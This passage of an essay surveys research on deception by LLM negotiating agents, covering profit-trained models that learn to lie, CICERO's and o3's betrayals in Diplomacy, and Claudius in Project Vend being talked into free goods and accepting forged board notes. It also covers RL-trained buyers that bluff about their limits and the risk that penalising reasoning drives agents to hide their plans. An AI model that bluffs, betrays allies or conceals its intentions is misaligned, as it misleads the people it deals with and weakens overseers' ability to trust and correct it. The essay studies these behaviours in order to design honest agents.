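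The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its share of the surplus. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training for profit produces deception even without a reward for deceiving. The evidence is good for buyers. Their price advantage almost vanished when the researchers removed the messages, so it must have come largely from what they said. The evidence is weaker for sellers, who still got high prices without messages, though they closed far fewer deals. In one example, a trained seller asked $7.00 for salt that was worth at most $6.17 to the buyer, while its opening message proposed "a mutually agreeable deal". The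 judge scored that negotiation 0 for honesty, but it may have counted a harsh price as a lie.

### Whom do listeners believe?

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured deception by its effect on listeners. They collected 1,224 messages from 200 games of Werewolf in which one player suspected or accused another. Each of 40 open models read the game from a villager's point of view and rated both players from −3 (strongly villager) to +3 (strongly wolf). The model then read the message and reported how far its beliefs had moved. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the accused player.

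| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| **Neutral** | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| **Distrusted** | +0.33 | +0.14 |

The researchers stress the first row, where listeners believed trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers. These listeners were wrong to trust the wolves in the first place, but they didn't necessarily mishandle the message. A listener who trusts two players equally has no reason to treat them differently unless something in their accusations gives one away.

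The bottom row is more worrying, because an accusation from a probable wolf should usually make the accused look more innocent. Models with at least 30 billion parameters got this right on average. When a wolf they distrusted accused someone, their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12 and their suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.47. The study did not test leading commercial models, which may do better.

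Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separate the skills of speakers and listeners. In their four-player version of Mafia, the outcome turns on a single exchange between a mafioso, a detective who tries to expose the mafioso, and a villager. They found that the mafia's chance of winning, p, fits the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is 0, the villager might as well toss a coin. Claude Sonnet 4 was close to this, while Grok 3 Mini was the best detector.

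The parameter v measures how strongly the villager responds to the quality of what it hears, so a higher v helps the villager only when the honest speaker is more convincing. If the detective is the better speaker by one point, raising v from 0.5 to 2 cuts the mafia's chance of winning from 38 to 12 percent. If the mafioso is better by one point, the same increase raises that chance from 62 to 88 percent.

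### One liar, or one honest dissenter

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude models could discover a liar without being warned that a source might be unreliable. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts gave overlapping reports, each covering part of this world, and one of the scouts lied at a fixed rate.

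Suppose the northern road allows 60 kilometres an hour and the southern road 50. Two honest scouts report 60 for the north, and a third scout lies and reports 15. A listener that averages the three reports gets 45 and wrongly takes the southern road. A listener that notices the contradiction can ignore the liar from then on. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

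In a companion test, which required the opposite skill, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held private facts that should have decided the choice for the better one. For the group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its own information was decisive and share it, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus.

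Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time over 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from tossing one coin for the whole group. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts rather than reasoning from them.

In both tests, a listener may hear one source contradict several others. In a hypothetical example, this dissenter might be right 30 percent of the time in groups with many liars and 90 percent of the time in honest teams. A listener that always sides with the majority would then be wrong in 30 percent of cases in the groups with many liars and 90 percent in the honest teams. One that always believes the dissenter would be wrong in 70 percent and 10 percent, respectively. More suspicion of dissenters therefore helps where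 there are many liars, but it makes honest teams much worse at using what their members know.

The listener must judge each source separately to do well in both settings. It could ask whether others have contradicted the source before, what the source would gain from being believed, and whether anyone can check the claim. Anthropic cites courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. But neither test mixed liars with honest dissenters, as a real market would.

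Memory could help listeners make these judgments. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) reports that agents with records of earlier games of Avalon, another hidden-role game, formed stable reputations. They described the same player as "straightforward" when its role was good and "subtle" when its role was evil. If that player became subtle in a later game, the others would have a reason to be careful.

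### Shopkeepers that believed their customers

The shop with the made-up payment account was part of Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. Customers talked the agent, called Claudius, into discount codes and lower prices, and got a bag of chips and a tungsten cube for free. They got much of this without lying, just by continuing to ask. One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25 percent employee discount when 99 percent of its customers were employees. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

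The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, perhaps because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Claudius also still accepted unsupported claims. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius accepted this, and then announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive.

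Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then with forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

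These customers were trying to break the system, so ordinary shoppers would probably do less damage. Even so, forged notes should not have worked on an agent that could have asked a human supervisor. Anthropic suspects training for helpfulness caused many of the problems, because it made the models behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Fixed procedures helped more than the chief executive did. For example, prompting Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price made its offers more realistic.

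### When sales agents persuade shopping agents

A December 2026 article from Salesforce, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a future where a shopping assistant talks to three car dealers' agents and comes back recommending a different car. It summarises three studies and claims that one persuader "shifted entire networks" of agents.

The underlying paper, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), supports a weaker claim. It covers 4,400 simulations in which 18 to 42 agents discussed policy statements for ten rounds and did no shopping. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Depending on the model and the network, 22 to 83 percent of agents moved noticeably toward a lone persuader. Agents the persuader won over also passed on its views.

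With two opposing persuaders, the average view ended close to what the model would say without discussion. Among GPT-4o agents, 57.8 percent started out neutral and then wavered between the sides. The article calls this polarisation, but polarised agents would settle into two camps. Its most useful finding for supervisors is that agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2 percent of messages, so anyone reading only the conversation would miss most of the changes.

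The second study, which is closer to shopping, used the test from *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which a seller's agent tries to steer a buyer's agent away from its preferred product. Venkit and colleagues report that adding images made commercial persuasion about 17 percent more effective than text alone. Such persuasion isn't necessarily deceptive. A buyer's agent that switches cars after seeing a useful chart may have served its principal well, and a test that counts only changes of mind can't distinguish this from manipulation.

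In the third study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale. When sellers received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, they did worse and buyers did better, although the list should have helped sellers demand something in return for each concession. The sellers identified what the buyers wanted but often just gave it to them. A buyer facing such a seller would gain by being open about everything except the price it was willing to pay.

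### Should an agent bluff for its principal?

The bread seller's false limit of $2.30 is a common kind of bluff in haggling. People disagree about whether such bluffs are wrong, and the question is harder when the bluffer is acting for someone else.

Defenders of bluffing argue that it deceives no one who knows the game. Buyers expect sellers to overstate their limits, so "I can't go below $2.30" is a move, much like a bet in poker. The buyer has no right to know the seller's true limit and can always walk away. The agent also owes its principal loyalty, and if the other side bluffs but the agent refuses to, the principal may get a worse deal. Silence can hurt the principal too, because when every other seller claims a high limit, one that won't name a figure may seem to have a low one.

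Critics reply that a bluff helps mainly when someone believes it, and a shopper who trusts a seller's agent hasn't agreed to be bluffed, as a poker player has. An agent's loyalty to its principal doesn't justify bluffing either, since principals can't authorise an agent to do what would be wrong for them to do themselves. A model that bluffs may also do so in millions of negotiations, and the same person may rely on it for advice and negotiate against it on the same day.

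The comparison with poker is fairly convincing when two firms' agents bargain and both firms accept bluffing about their limits. It doesn't extend to false claims about a cracked frame or a rival offer, because buyers reasonably rely on such claims. It is also weak when one side is an ordinary customer who doesn't know that bluffing is accepted.

The argument from loyalty depends on how much the principal loses when its agent is honest, and so far the loss looks small. Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their opponents got only a slightly larger share of the surplus, and the informed agents in the grocery experiment misled their opponents but still got worse prices. Neither study compared the same agent with and without permission to bluff, which would be a better test.

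An agent can also protect its principal's limit without lying. It could answer every question about the limit with "I don't discuss that, but I can offer it for $2.30." If it gives this answer whether the limit is $1.32 or $2.29, the buyer can't tell from the refusal which it is.

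## How can an agent's words and its moves be made to follow one plan?

A designer can connect an agent's words to its moves by having it choose a move first and then write messages that fit it, or by training the agent on the results of whole negotiations. Neither method makes the agent honest, since a bluff can fit a bargaining plan.

Language models need help making their words and moves follow one plan because they learn to write plausible text, which may not match any plan. For example, a buyer's agent might write "I can't go above $50" because hagglers often say that, and then offer $60. It might also reveal its true limit because the seller asked.

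### Learning to haggle from people

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to train words and decisions together. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points per person. At the end of a negotiation, each side separately reported what it thought they had agreed, and both got nothing if the reports differed. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict both the messages and the final division.

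The network wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. The researchers tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. The agent negotiated with a copy of the original network and became more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. They also tried having the agent look ahead. Before each turn, it wrote ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

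Only one of the two copies learned during this training. When the researchers let both learn, their messages drifted away from human language. The score depended on who got the items, so the agents had no reason to keep their messages understandable to people. For example, two agents could start using "ball ball ball" to mean three balls, which would serve them as well as English. The fixed partner had learned from people, so the learning agent had to keep writing messages that worked on it. The researchers also mixed more human conversations into the training.

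The table shows average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the original network | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| **Looking ahead** | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| **Both methods** | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The agent with both methods scored no better than the agent that only imitated people. It outscored the people it faced only because they did worse than before. It had learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked well on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. It also tended to write "I agree" and then make a counteroffer, perhaps because people in the training data rarely kept negotiating after reading those words.

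The agents also learned to feign interest in things they didn't want. In one negotiation, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It asked for the hats and the books, then gave up the books and got both hats, for all 10 points. The agent's words and moves followed one plan that included misleading the other side, and no one had programmed this tactic.

### CICERO

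Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate before each turn, but no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, 2022) introduced CICERO, an agent that negotiates in ordinary English. CICERO combines a language model with a separate program for planning moves.

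Suppose CICERO is playing England and talking to Germany. Meta describes a process that would work roughly like this:

1. CICERO predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far. If Germany has been complaining about Russia, it may expect Germany to attack Russia.
2. The planning program refines these predictions and looks for England's best move in response.
3. CICERO settles on an intended move for itself and one for its partner. For example, Germany's fleet should enter Sweden, and England's fleet in Norway should support it.
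4. The language model writes several possible messages that fit these intentions, such as "If you go to Sweden, I'll back you up from Norway."
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intentions or would weaken England's position.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the planner accounts for both how strong a move is and how likely people are to make it. It learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Staying close to human play matters because an excellent joint plan is useless if a human ally would never think of following it.

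In a Reddit discussion, MetaAI_Official, the research team's account, explained that giving the language model the intended moves also meant it no longer had to learn most of the strategy, or even which moves were legal. Without the intended moves, its messages contradicted both the agent's plans and the state of the game.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta reports that it sent an average of 130 messages a game, scored more than twice the players' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. These results show that the whole system worked, but not how much the conversation contributed.

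### Did CICERO win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate CICERO's tactics from its talk. They first ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, and in each game only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these three used full English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

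The kind of message made little difference. Copies of the planner that sent messages about moves gained about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that count toward winning, than copies that sent random messages, and this difference could easily be chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres. But copies of the same planner can probably predict one another quite well without talking, so this test may understate the value of talking to people.

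The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. CICERO won 20 of them. Because it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally skilled. The result still suggests that it played better than the people, but by a smaller margin than the 20 wins alone might imply.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the conversation began. They counted a suggestion as successful if the listener made the suggested move and hadn't already planned to make it. They also searched for broken commitments, where a player said it would make a move and didn't.

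| Sender and listener | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Person to person** | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| **Person to CICERO** | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| **CICERO to person** | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| **CICERO to CICERO** | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People persuaded one another about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. The players knew that a machine was taking part and became fairly good at identifying it, so they may have discounted its suggestions because they came from a machine rather than because CICERO argued badly.

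The evidence on commitments is weaker, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real. If the errors affected everyone equally, CICERO kept its commitments more often than people did. But people suspected 14.4 percent of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They also labeled about 5 percent of their own messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 2 percent of those they sent to one another.

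### Was CICERO honest?

Meta presents honesty as one of CICERO's tactics, but critics disagree. A 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. CICERO then promised to protect England there, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

CICERO is likely to break some promises even without planning to deceive, because it recalculates its intended move whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the most recent one. Suppose it sincerely promises to support Germany in Sweden, but Russia then offers a better deal and CICERO changes its plan. Germany loses the promised support. The filters compare a new message with the current plan, which doesn't ensure that CICERO will warn allies who are relying on an old one.

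A change of mind doesn't explain the North Sea case well, because France had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. The evidence supports Meta's claim as a description of how CICERO usually behaved more than as a guarantee. A designer who wanted a guarantee could make the planner treat each promise as a constraint on later moves, or require the agent to tell its ally when the plan changes. With either rule, the agent would win less often in a game that rewards betrayal.

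General language models have since played Diplomacy without special training. In 2025, the media company Every ran games between models from several developers, using software that described the board in text. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its allies. In one game, o3 gained Claude Opus 4's support with talk of a four-way draw, which was impossible, and then betrayed it. These models could evidently connect their talk to a plan without a separate planner like CICERO's. But they were playing one another, so the games don't show how they would have done in CICERO's league.

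### Letting a solver choose the strategy

CICERO's planner chooses from a list of legal moves, but there is no such list of possible sentences. To get around this, Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to treat instructions to the language model, such as "be firm" or "be friendly", as moves in a game. The model writes conversations under different instructions, and the researchers estimate how well each side does. A solver, a program that calculates equilibria, then chooses the instructions, and the model writes sentences that follow them.

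Suppose two agents divide a surplus of $50, and each can be firm or flexible. If one is firm and the other flexible, the firm agent gets $35 and the other $15. Two flexible agents get $25 each, and two firm ones fail to agree and get nothing. In one equilibrium, each agent is firm 40 percent of the time. Being firm then earns $21 on average (0.6 × $35), and so does being flexible (0.4 × $15 + 0.6 × $25), so neither agent can gain by changing these odds. The solver would draw "firm" or "flexible" with these probabilities, and the model would write a message to match.

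Gemp and colleagues tested this on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating. The guided agents earned more than unguided ones and were harder to exploit. But the solver can't choose a tactic that isn't on the list, and if the estimated payoffs are wrong, it finds the equilibrium of a different game.

A simpler version of this design uses a fixed rule instead of a solver. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tested OG-Narrator, a method from earlier research, in which the buyer's offers rise steadily from 50 to 100 percent of its budget while the language model supplies the words. Against sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.2, buyers using this rule closed 36 percent of single-product negotiations, compared with 96 percent for models that set their own prices. The rule ignored the seller's behaviour, and impatient sellers left before the offers became attractive,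 so matching an agent's words to its offers does not guarantee a good strategy.

### Separating offers from talk

If an agent writes "someone offered me $60 for this", it may be hard for software to tell whether $60 is an offer, a bluff or a piece of market information. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving agents separate commands for sending a message, making an offer, answering an offer and quitting. Only an offer and its acceptance can create a deal.

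The researchers know both reservation prices, so they can calculate each side's gain exactly from the accepted offer, whatever either side wrote. This let them score 15,000 negotiations between commercial models without asking people or another model to interpret the conversations. They could also use the calculated gain as a reward in training.

Separating the words from the offers makes a mismatch between them easier to find, but doesn't prevent one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar format in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In one example, a seller told a buyer that it would accept $60, but its formal move was a plain rejection, with no offer of $60 for the buyer to accept. In an ordinary chat, a reader would probably have counted the seller's message as an offer.

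In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) instead train a model on how moves lead to payoffs. They ask it questions, such as what the other player will earn from a given pair of choices, and reward correct answers. This could reduce contradictions between words and moves that come from misunderstanding the game, but a model that predicts payoffs correctly can still bluff.

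### Training a buyer on the final price

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized open model, to buy from an untrained copy of the same model. Their software stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that kind of mistake. The two haggled over 802 Amazon products, with up to six turns each, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing.

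If the buyer has budget B, the seller has cost C and they agree on price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When a profitable deal is possible, the buyer's reward is its share of the surplus. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal gives a negative reward. Walking away always gives 0. A buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required format gets −1.

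The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with very low offers. By about the twelfth round, these had become so low that many negotiations failed. It then raised its opening offers, and the deal rate recovered. From about the thirtieth round, it lowered them again, but negotiated for longer and still closed about 90 percent of the possible deals.

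| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Share of surplus when there was a deal | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B before training** | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| **Qwen3-30B after training** | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| **GPT-5.4 with high reasoning** | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |

The training also helped against difficult sellers. When the seller begged for more money, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. When the seller refused almost every offer, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40 percent of the negotiations, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

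The researchers illustrate the effect of training with a negotiation over a bottle of cologne. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and called this its "max budget". The seller accepted, so the buyer gained nothing. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, with the last offer accompanied by the claim "I can go no higher." The seller accepted $30, and the buyer earned a reward of 0.79.

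Liu and colleagues attribute the buyer's results in the last phase of training to better persuasion. The evidence is incomplete, because the buyer's offers changed along with its words. The buyer may have learned mainly that the seller gives in to repeated low offers. Liu and colleagues could test this by removing the messages and keeping the offers, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did in their study of bargaining over groceries.

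### When training undoes what a model has learned

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in both roles. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The reward was up to 1 point for the agent's share of the surplus, plus up to 1.5 points for using the commands correctly and avoiding contradictory offers. For example, an agent lost points if it accepted worse terms than it had already rejected.

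Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 percent. The smaller model also learned to adjust its offers to an item's value. On the cheapest items, its share against o3-mini, an opponent absent from its training, rose from 2 to 32 percent. But the larger model came to concede too little as a seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 49 percent.

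Reinforcement learning reversed most of this. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99 percent, but its share of the surplus returned to about 40 percent. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell back to 20 percent. The smaller model also became more willing to sell when no profitable deal was possible. Against o3-mini, the rate of such deals had fallen from 4 to 0.25 percent after imitation, then rose to 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

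The researchers blame the reward, which gave an agent no points for the surplus whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. The table compares this part of the reward with Liu and colleagues' version for a buyer whose limit is $50.

| Outcome | Liu and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's cost is $30, deal at $35** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Seller's cost is $30, no deal** | 0 | 0 |
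| **Seller's cost is $60, no deal** | 0 | 0 |
| **Seller's cost is $60, deal at $60** | −1 | 0 |

The last row explains the bad deals well, because an agent that loses no points for accepting a losing deal has little reason to check its limit. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals.

The flaw is a less convincing explanation for the lower shares. For the larger model as a seller, closing more deals was probably a real improvement. A 99 percent chance of getting 40 percent of the surplus yields about 40 percent on average. Before reinforcement learning, it closed only 49 percent of deals, so even a 68 percent share would have yielded an average of only 33 percent. But the smaller model as a buyer lost half of its share without closing more deals, so training reduced the quantity that the reward was meant to increase. The points for correct commands may have dominated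 the reward, or the training may have been too limited. The researchers describe their work as a pilot study.

### Rewarding what people prefer

A low price is not all that a buyer wants. AgoraBench, the set of tests that accompanies the MERIT study, covers nine kinds of market, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. In some of them, the buyer can choose between several products. The MERIT score therefore adds up three quantities, each worth about a third of the total:

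- the buyer's share of the surplus
- how far the buyer has moved the seller from the opening price toward the seller's cost
- how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted

The researchers set the weights by asking 180 people to choose between pairs of negotiations. The resulting score predicted people's choices better than profit did. But the first two quantities improve when the price falls, so the score still depends heavily on haggling.

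In one of the study's methods, none of which used reinforcement learning, the prompt explained the score and gave the agent feedback based on it. Across six buyer models facing DeepSeek-V3.2 sellers, the average score, out of about 3, rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several. The agents began to estimate the seller's cost explicitly. One buyer reasoned that if the cost was $400, a price of $450 would give it half of the surplus. Part of the gain came from telling the agents how the researchers would grade them.

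In the other method, the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. When there were several products to choose from, the model's deal rate rose from 65 to 93 percent and its score from 0.99 to 1.46. With a single product, it hardly improved. The model could also have learned to mislead, because the conversations it imitated came from a market that allowed deception, and people who prefer a negotiation because the buyer got a good price may not notice or mind that the buyer lied to get it.

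### Why the partner stays fixed

Chess, Go and poker programs became stronger than people through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. This works well in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain average result against anyone. For example, choosing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent.

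There is no such guarantee when the agents' interests partly agree. Suppose two agents get 10 points each if one takes the hats and the other takes the books, and nothing if both want the same items. In one self-play training run, the agents learn that whoever speaks first takes the hats. In another run, they learn that the first speaker takes the books. Each pair earns full points every time. But if the first speaker from one run meets the second speaker from the other, both ask for the same items and get nothing, because they learned different conventions.

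Bargaining carries this risk even when only the price is at stake, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Diplomacy also carries it, even though its players compete for a fixed number of territories, because the guarantee applies only to two-player games and Diplomacy's seven players need allies who understand them. CICERO's penalty for straying from human play addresses this risk, as do the fixed partners in the other training experiments.

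An agent trained with a fixed partner may learn to exploit that partner's weaknesses, as the repeated demands in *Deal or No Deal?* show. Liu and colleagues' buyer seems to have mostly avoided this. Its reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when it faced a GPT-5.4 seller, but GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion, from 0.40 to 0.18, because the new seller was tougher. Still, the trained buyer closed only 75 percent of these negotiations, compared with 91 percent for GPT-5.4, so it may have learned to push harder than some sellers will tolerate.

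Bergemann and colleagues suggest training the agent against several different models or earlier versions of itself. Some of the partners should probably be people, or at least models that walk away as readily as people do. Otherwise the agent may never learn that being stubborn can lose it deals.

### A reward that doesn't pay for bluffing

The buyer said it could go no higher than $30 but was willing to pay $56. Its reward depended on the price and the rules of the format, so the false statement carried no penalty and may have helped it earn 0.79. As in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' training experiment, no one had to reward lying directly.

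The trainer knows the agent's true limit, so the reward could include a penalty for stating a false one. Suppose that bluffing raises an agent's average share of the surplus from 0.6 to 0.8, and that a checking program catches 70 percent of bluffs but also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest negotiations. If the penalty is k, the average penalty is 0.7k for bluffing and 0.1k for honesty. Honesty therefore brings a higher average reward if 0.6k is greater than 0.2, so k must be more than one third.

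A poor checker would make this much harder. If it caught 50 percent of bluffs and flagged 40 percent of honest negotiations, the penalty would have to be more than 2, over twice the whole surplus. An agent facing such penalties might learn to say nothing. Promises in a long conversation can be hard to check, as the many false alarms from Wongkamjan and colleagues' software show. A stated price limit is easier to check because the checker only has to compare two numbers.

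Even an accurate checker would leave loopholes. An agent that can't say "$30 is my limit" might learn to say "$30 is already a stretch for me", which implies the same thing. The trainer could also search the agent's private reasoning for plans to mislead, but penalising those plans would be risky because the agent might keep following them and stop writing them down. The trainer would then lose some of the best evidence of the agent's intentions.

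A designer could also filter messages before the agent sends them, as CICERO does, but check them against the agent's true limit as well as its plan. If a buyer offered $30 but could pay more, the filter would block "I can go no higher" and allow "My offer is $30." The agent could still open low and concede slowly. Retraining Liu and colleagues' buyer with this filter would show how much of its 84 percent share depends on the bluff.

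## What makes an agent's message worth believing?

A message is worth believing if a liar couldn't have sent it or would have lost by sending it. Honest agents need such messages as much as their listeners do. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one informed agent could warn three others about a room that would kill them. Across 79 runs with an honest informed agent, about half of the others voiced doubts about its warning, including 84 percent of those running on Claude Opus 5. Of the doubters, 44 percent entered the fatal room, compared with 21 percent of the rest. The doubts were understandable, because a deceiver could have given the same warning about a safe room.

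A speaker can make its messages more credible by accepting a penalty for lying, providing evidence, committing to a reporting policy in advance or building a reputation. Each method works only under certain conditions, some of which software agents meet more easily than people do.

### A cost that falls mainly on liars

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic analysis of education as a costly signal. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less able workers y and the more able ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise is less than the cost to a less able worker if y* is more than 1, and more than the cost to a more able worker if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between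 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Even when signalling works, it can be wasteful. If the groups are equally large, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, the less able get 1 and the more able get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after subtracting the cost of their education, so both groups are worse off than with no signal.

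Effort in writing is a poor signal for language agents, because a model can praise a cracked bicycle as eloquently and cheaply as a sound one. A deposit works better. Suppose a seller gains $30 by claiming that a cracked frame is sound, and a marketplace's inspectors catch 40 percent of such lies. The marketplace holds a deposit D and keeps it if the inspectors find a lie. Lying then costs 0.4D on average, so it doesn't pay if 0.4D is more than $30, which means that the deposit must exceed $75. An honest seller gets the whole deposit back. (If the marketplace also cancels the sale when it catches a lie, $45 is enough, because the liar keeps the $30 only 60 percent of the time.)

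When detection is less reliable, the deposit has to be larger. If the only errors are missed lies, an honest seller with enough cash can still post a large deposit safely. False accusations are a bigger problem because honest sellers can then lose money too.

| Lies caught | Honest sellers wrongly accused | Deposit must exceed | Honest seller's average loss at that deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | $75 | $0 |
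| 10% | 0% | $300 | $0 |
| 40% | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| 40% | 20% | $150 | $30 |
| 40% | 40% | No deposit works | – |

In the fourth case, the average loss of $30 exceeds the $25 that an honest seller expects to gain from the sale, so she would leave the market, and the deposit would prevent lying only because no trade took place.

A deposit also deters only those who take the money into account. The shopkeeping agent that made up a payment account had nothing to gain from it, so a penalty might not have changed what it wrote. But a deposit could still compensate the customers and give the agent's principal a reason to use a more reliable agent.

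### Silence as bad news

Some claims can come with proof. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that if proof is free and sellers can't lie, a seller of bad goods can't pass for average by saying nothing, even with no competitors. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

Suppose an inspection gives each bicycle a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and each point is worth $20 to the buyer.

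1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay for an average score of 3, or $60.
2. A seller with a 5 can get $100 by showing the report, and so does.
3. Silence now means a score from 1 to 4, which is worth $50 on average. A seller with a 4 therefore shows the report and gets $80.
4. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, worth $40 on average, so a seller with a 3 shows the report too. A seller with a 2 follows for the same reason.
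5. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing the report, so the buyer pays $20 when a seller is silent.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. In Grossman's example, a seller who says a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has the information. Suppose half of the sellers never had an inspection. Sellers whose reports show a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and hide among them, and the buyer values a silent seller's bicycle at about $51. The bad sellers gain at the expense of those without reports, whose bicycles are worth $60 on average. This is a serious limitation for language agents, which often know little about what they are selling. "My principal didn't tell me" is a plausible excuse, and a principal could keep an agent ignorant on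 purpose.

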